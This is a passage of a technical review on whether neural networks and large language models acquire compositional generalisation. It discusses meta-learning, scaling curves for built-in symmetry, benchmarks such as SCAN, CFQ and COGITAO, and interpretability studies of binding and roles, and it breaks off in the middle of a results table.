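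The network learned something narrower than a general ability to apply rules. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained it, and it scored 95.2% on Lake and Baroni's validation episodes. But of the 200 grammars in those episodes, 178 used a combination of rule types already seen in training, and only one contained a rule type that was not in training, so the episodes mostly tested new word meanings.

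Willkomm and colleagues then gave the network two rules of familiar types. Rule f reverses the order of its two arguments, and rule g keeps it. The network could apply f three times in a row perfectly. When an instruction used f, then g, then f again, it got none right, although it answered both parts correctly 98.8% of the time when they came as separate questions. Usually it answered as if all three were f. The result shows that the network can fail to combine rules it can apply separately, even on instructions no longer than those in training. It does not show that the network is less systematic than people, because nobody has tested people on these instructions.

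Lake and Baroni expected success only on episodes like those in training, and Willkomm and colleagues argue that training on this combination too would only add one more familiar structure. They also cite *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which applies the method to puzzles on coloured grids. Accuracy on three-step puzzles fell from 87% to 21% when training included no two-step examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) objects instead that Lake and Baroni do not explain how their training guarantees systematic behaviour, the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for.

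Lindemann, Koller and Titov tried a more general version of the same idea by pretraining T5 on synthetic syntactic transformations. They chose the kinds of change to sentence structure, and T5 had to learn to carry them out.

Moisio and colleagues describe several methods of augmentation by grammar, which adds examples for the task itself. The simplest swap words or short fragments that appear in similar contexts. One of these, GECA, handles only fragments of one or two words, so it cannot identify "a cat on a mat" as a noun phrase. Methods that swap whole phrases, such as the one behind CSL-T5, can, but in practice they recreate the test sentences. Moisio and colleagues' own additions to COGS do not, although they were also produced with a hand-written grammar.

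| Method | What people supply | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning | A program that generates grammars, or a list of interchangeable words | How to work out a new grammar from examples |
| Synthetic transformations | The kinds of change to sentence structure | How to carry them out, and how to reuse this skill |
| Augmentation by grammar | A grammar, or a method for finding one | The task, from examples that may include the tested combinations |
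| Added constructions | A grammar for the extra phrases | That the tested phrase behaves like the others |

None of these methods fixes a rule in the model, so they support the claim that an ordinary network can acquire compositional behaviour by training. They do not support Sutton's advice to leave human knowledge out, because in each case someone who understood the structure wrote it down or wrote a program to find it. When comparing how much data networks need, these methods belong with built-in bias. A network trained on thousands of grammars learns the next one from 14 examples because of what its designers put into the earlier ones. But a bias that comes from data, unlike a rule in the architecture, can change with further training if it turns out to be wrong.

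The clearest evidence for scale would be a network that got enough variety from ordinary text to generalise, without a designer choosing it. The richest training set used by Moisio and colleagues had only five natural kinds of noun phrase, while English has many more, including possessives ("the cat's owner") and compounds ("a fire engine"). They think the gap between lexical and structural generalisation would be insignificant on real text, but they did not test this.

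## Whether the advantage of built-in structure lasts as models grow

Sutton predicts that built-in knowledge eventually stops helping as computing budgets grow. A comparison at a single size cannot test this, because a network with built-in structure might lead at that size and trail at a larger one. Researchers have to train networks with and without built-in structure at many sizes and compare how quickly their errors fall as size increases.

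### How to read a scaling curve

In many fields, a network's error falls roughly as a power of the computation that goes into training it:

error = F / C^γ

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, F sets the overall level of the error, and the exponent γ sets how fast the error falls as C grows. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with steepness γ. With γ = 0.25, halving the error takes 16 times as much computation.

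Suppose that a plain network has γ = 0.25, and that a network with built-in structure starts with half its error. What happens next depends on the structured network's exponent:

| Structured network's exponent | Plain error ÷ structured error at the start | The same after 10,000 times the computation | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.8 | It closes, then reverses |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | It stays constant |
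| 0.35 | 2 | 5 | It widens |

A structured network also loses its lead if its built-in rule is slightly wrong, such as one that treats "run" and "jump" as interchangeable everywhere. The rule causes an error that more computation cannot remove, so the structured network's error levels off while the plain network's keeps falling. Under Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem, by contrast, the lead stays constant because structure reduces the number of examples needed by a fixed factor.

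A constant ratio between two models' error rates is easy to miss in a table of test scores. If one model always makes twice as many errors as the other, they might score 80% and 90% when both are small, and 98% and 99% when both are large, so the gap shrinks from ten points to one.

### Symmetry in physics

The best scaling curves for built-in structure come from physics. They measure whether a network benefits from a built-in assumption that the laws of motion are the same in every direction, not whether it can compose phrases in a language. They are still relevant because Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out was general.

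Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how solid objects fall and collide. Each network receives the surfaces of 3 to 10 objects at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. If the whole scene rotates, including the direction of gravity, the outcome rotates with it. They compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant under rotations, shifts and reflections. The standard transformer also had some built-in structure, since both networks treated the surface pieces as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole.

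For training budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the fitted curves were

standard: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the standard network's error at every compute budget. The standard network would need roughly 13 times as much computation to match that error, according to the first formula.

If the formulas are taken literally, the lead narrows from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.8 over this range, and the curves would cross at around 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty in the exponents is larger than the difference between them, so the results are consistent with a lead that stays constant, slowly narrows or slowly widens. Brehmer and colleagues estimate that the largest language models of the time used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times more than their own largest run, and make no claim about that range.

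Comparing networks by operation count also favours the equivariant network, because its software used the hardware less efficiently. Two networks with the same nominal count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, so much of a 13-fold reduction in operations might not shorten training, at least until someone writes better software.

A second experiment held computation fixed and varied the amount of distinct training data. The equivariant network's lead was much larger when data were scarce, but this extra lead disappeared when the standard network trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the same scenes. With plentiful fresh data, the copies made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. So in this task, training on transformed copies could replace built-in symmetry to save data but not to save computation.

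Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found the steeper slope. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each of its atoms, a task that otherwise requires expensive quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained on up to 34 million molecules. In all their networks, atoms exchange information with one another, and the networks differ in how they handle direction:

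| Network | How it handles direction | Exponent γ | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw positions, with no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times as much |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that record finer directional detail | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

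The last column follows from the exponents, so the lead grows with every increase in budget. A model with a steeper curve can still have the higher error at small budgets. At 10¹⁵ operations the fitted error is 0.70 for eSEN and 0.49 for GemNet-OC, but the curves cross at about 12 times that budget, and eSEN has the lower error beyond that point. Someone who compared them only at a very small budget would pick the wrong model for larger ones.

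Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in hours on identical hardware, and the more symmetric networks still had steeper curves. This answers the objection about inefficient software, at least for these networks.

They then tried to give the unconstrained network the same advantage through training. In one experiment, they added a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent did not change, and training took six times as much computation. In another, they trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes. Randomly rotated copies kept the unconstrained network from overfitting, but its exponent stayed at about 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing. They tested only one kind of penalty, so a better one might work.

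Symmetry can't fully explain the slopes. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have built-in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Within eSEN, the exponent also improved when the network could use higher-order quantities, with the symmetry unchanged. The slope seems to depend on how much a network can express within that symmetry. Theory doesn't yet explain such a large change in slope. A molecule of n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three of them, which looks like too few.

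There are other reasons for caution. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only models that fit on a single graphics processor. They left out standard transformers, which trained unstably on this task, so their unconstrained network may be a weaker baseline than the one Brehmer and colleagues used. Both papers also note that some prominent recent systems for predicting protein structure and molecular shapes dropped equivariance and trained on transformed copies of the data instead.

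Networks can also learn much symmetry. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how far a network departs from a symmetry, layer by layer, and found that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect equivariance more than architecture does. Even networks designed to be equivariant departed from the symmetry, partly because of their non-linear functions. But whatever the architecture, networks were less equivariant on test data and unfamiliar data than on their training data.

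These measurements show that in at least one field a correct built-in symmetry can help more as budgets grow, which contradicts a general reading of Sutton's lesson. They are much weaker evidence about language, because rotational symmetry is exact and known in advance, while the words that can replace one another in English change with the context. The tests also used held-out molecules and scenes of the same kind as the training data, not combinations of parts left out of training.

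### Pretrained models against specialised parsers

Semantic parsing has no scaling curves as clear as these, but two older studies examined model size directly. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) compared T5, at sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, with architectures designed for compositional generalisation. One, CGPS, keeps two separate encodings of each word, so that the structure of a command does not depend on which verb it contains. Another, LANE, learns to replace parts of a command with variables and solve it piece by piece.

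| System | SCAN "jump" | SCAN length | CFQ, high-divergence splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million parameters, no pretraining | 1.4 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| T5, 60 million | 84.1 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| T5, 3 billion | 99.0 | 3.3 | 40.2 |
| T5, 11 billion | 98.3 | 2.0 | 40.9 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 20.3 | 7.1 |
| LANE | 100 | 100 | Not tested |

Pretrained models matched CGPS on "jump" without any special design. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together in the network's internal vectors, so the model treats "jump" like other verbs. This doesn't help with length, where larger T5 models did worse.

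The advantage of built-in structure can disappear when the task changes, even if models don't grow. CGPS had a large lead over networks trained from scratch on SCAN's "jump" test, but on CFQ it fell behind an ordinary transformer, which scored 17.8%. Its structure suited SCAN, where most of the difficulty is in swapping one verb for another, but hurt it on CFQ's richer language. LANE was perfect on SCAN, but its method of finding expressions would have needed changes before it could run on CFQ.

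Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, went up to 540 billion parameters, with Google's PaLM. They used COGS, CFQ and two datasets based on more natural requests: GeoQuery, with questions about geography, and SMCalFlow-CS, with calendar requests. They adapted the pretrained models in three ways, and the effect of size depended on which one they used:

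- **Fine-tuning**, which adjusts all the model's weights on the task. Larger models were no better than smaller ones, or were worse, except on CFQ.
- **Prompt tuning**, which leaves the model alone and trains a small set of extra inputs. Larger models improved more than with fine-tuning, and sometimes overtook fine-tuned models of the same size.
- **Examples in the prompt**, with no training at all. Larger models were consistently better, but the largest usually did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models.

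On the high-divergence splits of CFQ, PaLM with 540 billion parameters answered only about 8% of questions correctly from examples in the prompt. PaLM reached 21.7% when the researchers used the correct answer to choose the most helpful examples.

Fine-tuned models tended to reproduce common patterns from the training data, and larger models did not reliably avoid this. When asked what river flows through a place, the 11-billion-parameter T5 wrote the query for a river located there. In the training data, the "located" pattern followed "river" 51 times and the correct pattern followed it 4 times. When asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the user's team, while the largest created an event called "Team Meeting". Flawed test items explain only about 10–15% of the errors on these two datasets, so the models had much room to improve.

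In Fu and Liu's later experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored about twice as high on CFQ's high-divergence splits as the 11-billion-parameter T5 had. The newer model is smaller, so the gain came from something other than parameter count, such as more or better pretraining text. But the same Llama still did poorly on SCAN's length test, and larger encoders did not reliably improve Wei's parser on SLOG.

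The 2020 and 2022 studies were right that adding parameters and fine-tuning is a poor way to get compositional generalisation, but they were wrong as a forecast for CFQ. They don't show how the advantage of built-in grammar changes with model size, because neither study enlarged a parser with built-in grammar alongside the plain models.

### Large models on new combinations

Recent tests of frontier models use freshly generated puzzles, which reduces the chance that the answers appeared in a model's pretraining data. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle applies a sequence of transformations to the objects in a grid, such as moving them up one square and then rotating them. There are 28 transformations, and their order matters.

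They first trained four kinds of small network from scratch, with about a million parameters each. Three had helpful built-in structure, such as explicit information about objects or a layer that repeats a number of times set by the network. The best network solved about 80% of puzzles with familiar pairs of transformations. None solved more than 0.1% of puzzles with new pairs, even when training had included each transformation by itself. Larger networks and more training samples did not help much. The extra samples were new grids, not new sequences of transformations, so this result agrees with the other evidence that coverage matters more than quantity. The experiment also shows that a loosely helpful bias can be too weak to improve generalisation to new pairs.

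They then gave five commercial and open models the same kind of puzzle, with five solved examples in the prompt. In one version the prompt named the transformations ("translate_up"). In the other it used meaningless codes ("t1"), and the model had to work out their meaning from the examples. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles the two best models solved:

| Combination to apply | Gemini 3 Pro, names | Gemini 3 Pro, codes | o3, names | o3, codes |
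|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar; examples also show single steps | 39 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Familiar; examples show only combinations | 35 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| New; examples also show single steps | 14 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| New; examples show only combinations | 11 | 4 (of 49) | 0 | 1 |
| New and deeper | 24 | 15 | 6 | 13 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro did well on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. OpenAI's o3 solved fewer than half of even the familiar ones, so its low scores on new combinations partly reflect trouble with the puzzles themselves. The other three models, DeepSeek-R1T2, GPT-4.1 mini and a fast coding version of Grok, solved no new pairs.

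Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report that the models do significantly better when they have the names. Gemini clearly did on familiar combinations, solving 74 out of 100 with the names and 55 without them. On new combinations, the names helped Gemini in two of three tests and o3 in none.

They also conclude that scale alone does not solve COGITAO. Their table can't establish this, because the five models differ in training and design as well as size, and each had one attempt per puzzle. Scores on the new combinations ranged from zero for GPT-4.1 mini to about a third for Gemini 3 Pro with named transformations. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 4, and OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores are for an earlier generation. The models also received each puzzle as a single prompt, without a harness, a program that could split the task into several calls to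 the model.

*COGITAO* mostly tests systematicity. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests productivity with ScaleLogic, which generates logic problems of any depth. Each problem lists facts and rules in plain English ("If anyone is a mammal, then they are not a bird") and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The other three have proofs of the same kind with one link removed or reversed, so a model has to look for a proof instead of relying on surface clues.

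The test covered six models at depths from 4 to 32, with 30 problems at each depth. Chance is 25%. GPT-4o was near chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four models that reason at length before answering (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5) lasted longer but declined markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5 is reported as still above chance at depth 32. With 30 problems per depth, small differences between models mean little, but all six declined with depth. Some of these models now have successors, including GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's current cheaper model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

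Training on such problems let a model with 4 billion parameters do nearly as well as the largest one. At depth 28 it scored 40%, and only the 397-billion-parameter Qwen, about a hundred times its size, matched that.

For this training, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, and counted the steps T that the small model needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to depth D. They found T ∝ D^γ, where γ was 1.05 for problems with only if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic, with "and", "or", "not" and rules about everyone. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as many steps in the simplest logic and six times as many in the richest. A model twice the size had slightly lower exponents, 0.99 and 2.53. Changing the order of the problems made more difference. In a logic of intermediate richness, the exponent was 1.33 when training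 moved gradually from shallow to deep problems and 2.36 when it used only the deepest problems.

They conclude that failures at long chains of reasoning come from training rather than from a limit of the transformer. The steady power laws support this, because training worked at every depth they tested. But the trained models had not learned a rule that works at every depth. Those trained to depths 12 and 14 dropped to guessing at about three times the trained depth. A parser with a correct grammar works at any depth, provided it chooses the words' types correctly.

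### Where the measurements are missing

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, August 2026) reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including graphs, tables, molecules and images. It examines whether language models can learn through language the structure that specialised architectures have built in. The review finds no evidence that language models generally replace these architectures. Researchers in several fields tried text-only representations, found them insufficient, and then put structure back in elsewhere. Protein researchers, for example, added tokens that describe a protein's three-dimensional shape.

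Two of its examples show why accuracy alone can mislead. In one study, describing the same graph to the same model in different words changed accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. In another, removing the language model from three forecasting systems left much smaller systems that did as well or better in most comparisons. Shuffling the input sequence barely changed the forecasts, although order is essential to a time series.

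The strongest evidence for scale in the review is MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters. It beat networks with built-in graph structure on several of ten benchmarks, whereas smaller models of the same kind had trouble with rings and branches. We would expect this pattern if the advantage of built-in structure shrank as models grew, but MoLFormer may also have had far more pretraining data than its rivals. Rezaee considers it unproven that MoLFormer would still do better if the models had equal data and computation.

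Such equal comparisons are rare. Of the 12 comparisons that matter most to the review, only 4 report or control the computation each side used. In 4 of the 12, one side had information that the other lacked. Only two studies specifically test whether a model's answer stays the same under a transformation that shouldn't change it, and both measure this indirectly. Five of the 15 main benchmarks have no specialised model to compare with. One person screened the papers and wrote the review, which compares language models with specialised ones, a broader subject than compositional generalisation. Its criticism of missing controls doesn't depend on that person's judgements.

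The same evidence is missing for language. To learn whether the advantage of a built-in grammar shrinks, holds steady or grows with model size, researchers would have to train models with and without a grammar at several sizes, on the same text and with the same computation, and test them on combinations that the text leaves out. None of the parsing studies above did this. The closest is the comparison of syntactic language models by Wang, Tu and colleagues, but it covered too few sizes to estimate a trend, and it supplied the grammatical structure as brackets in the training text instead of building it into the architecture.

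## Whether large networks learn roles and bindings by themselves

If scale is enough, a large network trained on ordinary text should develop something like roles, fillers and rules without a designer building them in. Griffiths and colleagues left open whether this happens. Researchers can't tell from test scores, because a network might reach the right answer either by combining parts or by drawing on similar sentences from training. They therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes an input.

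### How researchers look for roles

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose researchers collect a model's vector for "doctor" from many sentences, half with the doctor as agent and half with the doctor as patient. They train a small classifier to predict the role from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, then test it on new sentences. A high score shows that the vector carries information about the role, as Redhardt and colleagues' decoders showed for modules, but it does not show that the rest of the network uses this information.

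Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by swapping them between runs. They run the model on two inputs, copy the activations at one place from the second run into the first, and let the model finish. If they are right about what that place encodes, the answer should change in a way they can predict. They can also use ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing which abilities suffer.

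In an early study, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen, Smolensky and colleagues looked directly for Smolensky's tensor products. In their simplest case, an encoder condenses a list such as 3, 6, 7 into one vector, and a decoder writes the list out again. They built a replacement for the encoder that binds each digit to its position by a tensor product, adds the products and applies a linear map. They trained the replacement to reproduce the encoder's vectors, then passed its output to the original decoder. If the decoder still writes the right list, the encoder's vectors behave like tensor products.

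McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, describes the match as very strong for both recurrent networks and transformers, whether they copied the list or reversed it. The evidence was weaker for sentences. The 2018 paper reported that an unordered bag of words accounted for most of what four sentence-encoding networks represented, and McCoy calls later results on natural language only promising.

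### Tags that link a name to a fact

A language model has to bind things whenever a text mentions two of the same kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. Their main model was a LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vector of each name and each country:

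vector("France") ≈ France + tag 1

vector("Thailand") ≈ Thailand + tag 2

"Alice" has tag 1 and "Bob" has tag 2. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

This makes an unusual prediction. If researchers add the difference between the two tags to France's vector and subtract it from Thailand's, the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. If they also swap the tags on the names, the two changes should cancel out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference by averaging over 500 texts and measured how often the model still gave the original, correct answer:

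| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Adding the vectors for "dog" and "cat" together lost their roles, but addition works here because each word keeps its own vector at its own place in the text.

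The tags are fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large model of two families, and swapping them worked better in larger models, as advocates of scale would expect. Tags also transferred between tasks. With three pairs in a text, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from short biographies. But in one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

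These texts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their experiment works like this:

- The first text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves.
- The second reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves.

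They copied the activations from the end of the second question into the model's run on the first text. If those activations point to the second pair in the list, the model should answer "jam". If they point to Ann's pair, it should answer "ale", and if they point to the word "pie" itself, it should answer "pie".

A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model used all three pointers. The pointer to a place in the list decided the answer near the beginning and end of a 20-item list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others landed on neighbouring pairs. A formula that mixed all three pointers reached 95% agreement with the model's predictions. A computer program that looks up a name in a table is equally reliable on every row, so this kind of learned binding only approximates the symbolic kind.

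### Variables in a large language model

Tags record which things go together. A rule in Marcus's sense also needs variables, which can stand for any word at all. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using the patterns that Marcus had played to infants. In the ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. For example, a prompt might contain

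lamp fork lamp

river salt river

moon green

and the model has to supply "moon". If the first two lines were "lamp fork fork" and "river salt salt", the right answer would be "green". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so associations between words could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

Each attention layer contains many heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. Yang and colleagues identified three types of head that work in sequence:

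1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each complete line with the two before it. They pass on where the match is, which amounts to labelling the third word A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the labels of the earlier third words and predict that the next label is A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has the role A in the unfinished line, "moon", and copy it.

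To test the first two types, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the third word was the same but its role differed, such as "lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp". Copying a head's output from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer the other rule would give. Disabling the most important heads of any one type quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. When they instead disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get this effect.

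The labels are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two types of head depended mostly on the role but also carried some information about which word had it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model implements an approximate version of the procedure, and suggest that this might explain why a model's reasoning, like people's, is partly affected by the subject matter. The swapping experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they don't show what goes wrong in the other 5% of cases.

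Yang and colleagues think their result counts against the claim that a network needs innate machinery for symbols, but supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that systematic thought needs symbols of some kind. In the terms of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, this network would be an inexact implementation of a symbolic system. The transformer's built-in structure might also explain part of the result. Attention compares items by similarity, and it separates the information it uses to find an item from the information it then copies. Both seem useful for handling variables.

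### What makes the mechanism appear

Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task. Each prompt has one complete example and the first two words of a second, such as "lamp fork lamp moon green", and the network predicts the sixth word. Their standard network was a transformer with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

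They wanted to know whether the network represents the rule separately from the words, and they measured this with a "flip rate":

1. Take 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words, and record the activations at the third word, where the two kinds of prompt differ.
2. Average the activations for each rule. The words cancel out, so the difference between the two averages reflects the rule.
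3. On a new ABA prompt, subtract the ABA average at the third word and add the ABB average, in every layer. On a new ABB prompt, do the reverse.
4. Count how often the network now gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires.

For "lamp fork lamp moon green", a flip means the network answers "green" instead of "moon", although the prompt still shows an ABA pattern. A flip rate of 100% means the edit works whatever the words are.

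The flip rate depended on how varied the training data were:

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

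The last row concerns training in which every word is tied to a role, so "lamp" might appear only as A and "fork" only as B. A network can then recognise an ABA example from its third word alone and answer with whichever query word is an A-word, without comparing the words. Networks trained this way scored close to the maximum on prompts like those in training. Li and Webb then reversed the roles at test time, so that A-words appeared as B. Networks trained on 100 words with fixed roles failed, but networks trained on much larger vocabularies still answered correctly.

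The effect of vocabulary size fits the experiments on coloured shapes, where networks needed to see a smaller share of the combinations when the grid was larger. With 50 words there are about 11 million possible prompts, and the 2 million in the training set cover 18% of them. With 500 words, 2 million prompts cover less than 0.002%. The networks developed the more general mechanism with the larger vocabulary, where they saw a much smaller share of the possible prompts.

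Li and Webb measured the 0% flip rate for 50 words when the network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 words, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95% accuracy. These networks first found a solution based on word statistics and later replaced it. The transformers that learned linear rules changed in the opposite direction, first learning a general method and then drifting towards memorising.

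The delay in developing the symbolic mechanism was longer in the larger model. A tiny transformer with half a million parameters, also trained on 50 words, took longer to reach 95% accuracy but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. Redhardt and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger perceptrons generalised better.

### How much the transformer contributes

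Li and Webb next removed the features of the transformer that seemed most useful for handling symbols, one at a time. They used a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate weights for every position in the prompt | 100% |
| No separation between what attention matches on and what it copies | 100% |
| A small learned network in place of the similarity comparison | About 90% |
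| Plain multilayer perceptron without attention | 100% |

The perceptron's flip rate fell as Li and Webb tied more words to roles, just as the transformer's did. They conclude that the variety of the data, rather than the architecture, drives the mechanism. The transformer's advantage was that it reached its maximum accuracy after about 20,000 training steps, while the perceptron took about 40,000.

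Halving the training steps is a modest improvement. At 24 prompts a step, the transformer still needed about 480,000 prompts, while Marcus's infants learned one such pattern in two minutes. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the infants had been hearing speech for seven months and the network had to learn how to infer a rule as well as the rules themselves. But the infants also recognised the pattern in syllables they hadn't heard earlier in the experiment. Li and Webb drew the words for their prompts from a fixed vocabulary, so the networks had been trained on each word many times.

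They repeated the experiment on binding, with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping estimated tags changed the answer in 100% of cases for both the transformer and a perceptron. This rate fell to 23% when the vocabulary had only five words, and to 44% when every word was tied to one role.

The networks developed symbol abstraction heads, which infer the rule, but not the symbolic induction and retrieval heads, which apply it. Yang and colleagues had found all three in Llama 3. The small transformers instead stored the two query words in separate parts of the final vector, and later layers rotated these parts according to the rule, so that the right word ended up in the position that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads develop only with more varied rules, but they haven't tested this, and they don't know how the perceptron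 solves the task.

The prompts are also only five words long. A perceptron that receives each word in a fixed slot only has to compare the third slot with the first two and then choose between the fourth and the fifth. Sentences require much more, since roles can appear anywhere in them. So the experiment is good evidence that a network can separate a rule from the words it applies to without attention, but weak evidence that architecture is unimportant for language in general. Li and Webb also chose how varied the data would be, as in the earlier experiments on variety. Llama 3 is the better example of a network for which ordinary text was varied enough.

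### Measuring how well a network obeys the homomorphism equation

An and Du's homomorphism error measures how far a network's vectors depart from Montague's equation, which is broader than looking for particular mechanisms such as binding tags or attention heads. An and Du train a small operator G to predict the vector for a whole expression from its parts, and measure G's error separately for modifiers ("jump twice") and for sequences ("look then walk").

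They trained small transformers on a language like SCAN and inserted meaningless words into the training commands, as in "foo jump bar thrice". The test commands had no such words but were longer than those in training. As the number of meaningless words rose from 0 to 15, the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012 and average test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. The sequence error hardly changed. Increasing the number of layers from 1 to 10 made little difference to either error or to accuracy.

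The 73% is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy varied by only about five points and the meaningless words could have caused both changes independently. An and Du therefore added the modifier error to the training objective. This lowered the error and raised accuracy on the longer commands. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but they don't state its size.

The measure has a more basic flaw. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice". In the version used for training, G receives both vectors, so it can learn to average them exactly, whatever the network has learned. The penalty can therefore shrink without the network becoming more compositional, and it is unclear why accuracy improved. The sequence error has the same flaw, which may be why it barely responded to the meaningless words.

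### Who did what to whom

The experiments so far used names in lists and patterns of random words. Sentences with an agent and a patient are closer to what SLOG and COGS test. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the vectors that four language models compute for sentences like these:

- "The lawyer saved the author."
- "The author was saved by the lawyer." (the same event in different syntax)
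- "The author saved the lawyer." (the opposite event in the same syntax)

In all four models, the vector for the first sentence was closer to the vector for the third than to the vector for the second. The 117 people who rated the sentences' similarity gave the opposite ranking. Syntax influenced the models' vectors more than roles did, while people gave more weight to roles.

Denning and colleagues then asked whether the models represented the roles at all. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and trained a classifier to say whether two sentences had the same roles, always testing it on constructions it had not seen. Its accuracy was mostly below 60% when it used the models' layer vectors, and 79% when it used a single attention head in BERT. Guessing gives 50%. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than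 to the patient in most constructions. So BERT does compute the roles, but they have little influence on the vector for the whole sentence.

The newest of these four models dates from 2023. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested more recent ones with sentences like "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". They asked each model who had treated someone, and also trained linear probes to read the doctor's role from its activations:

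| Correct answers (%) | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 79.0 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
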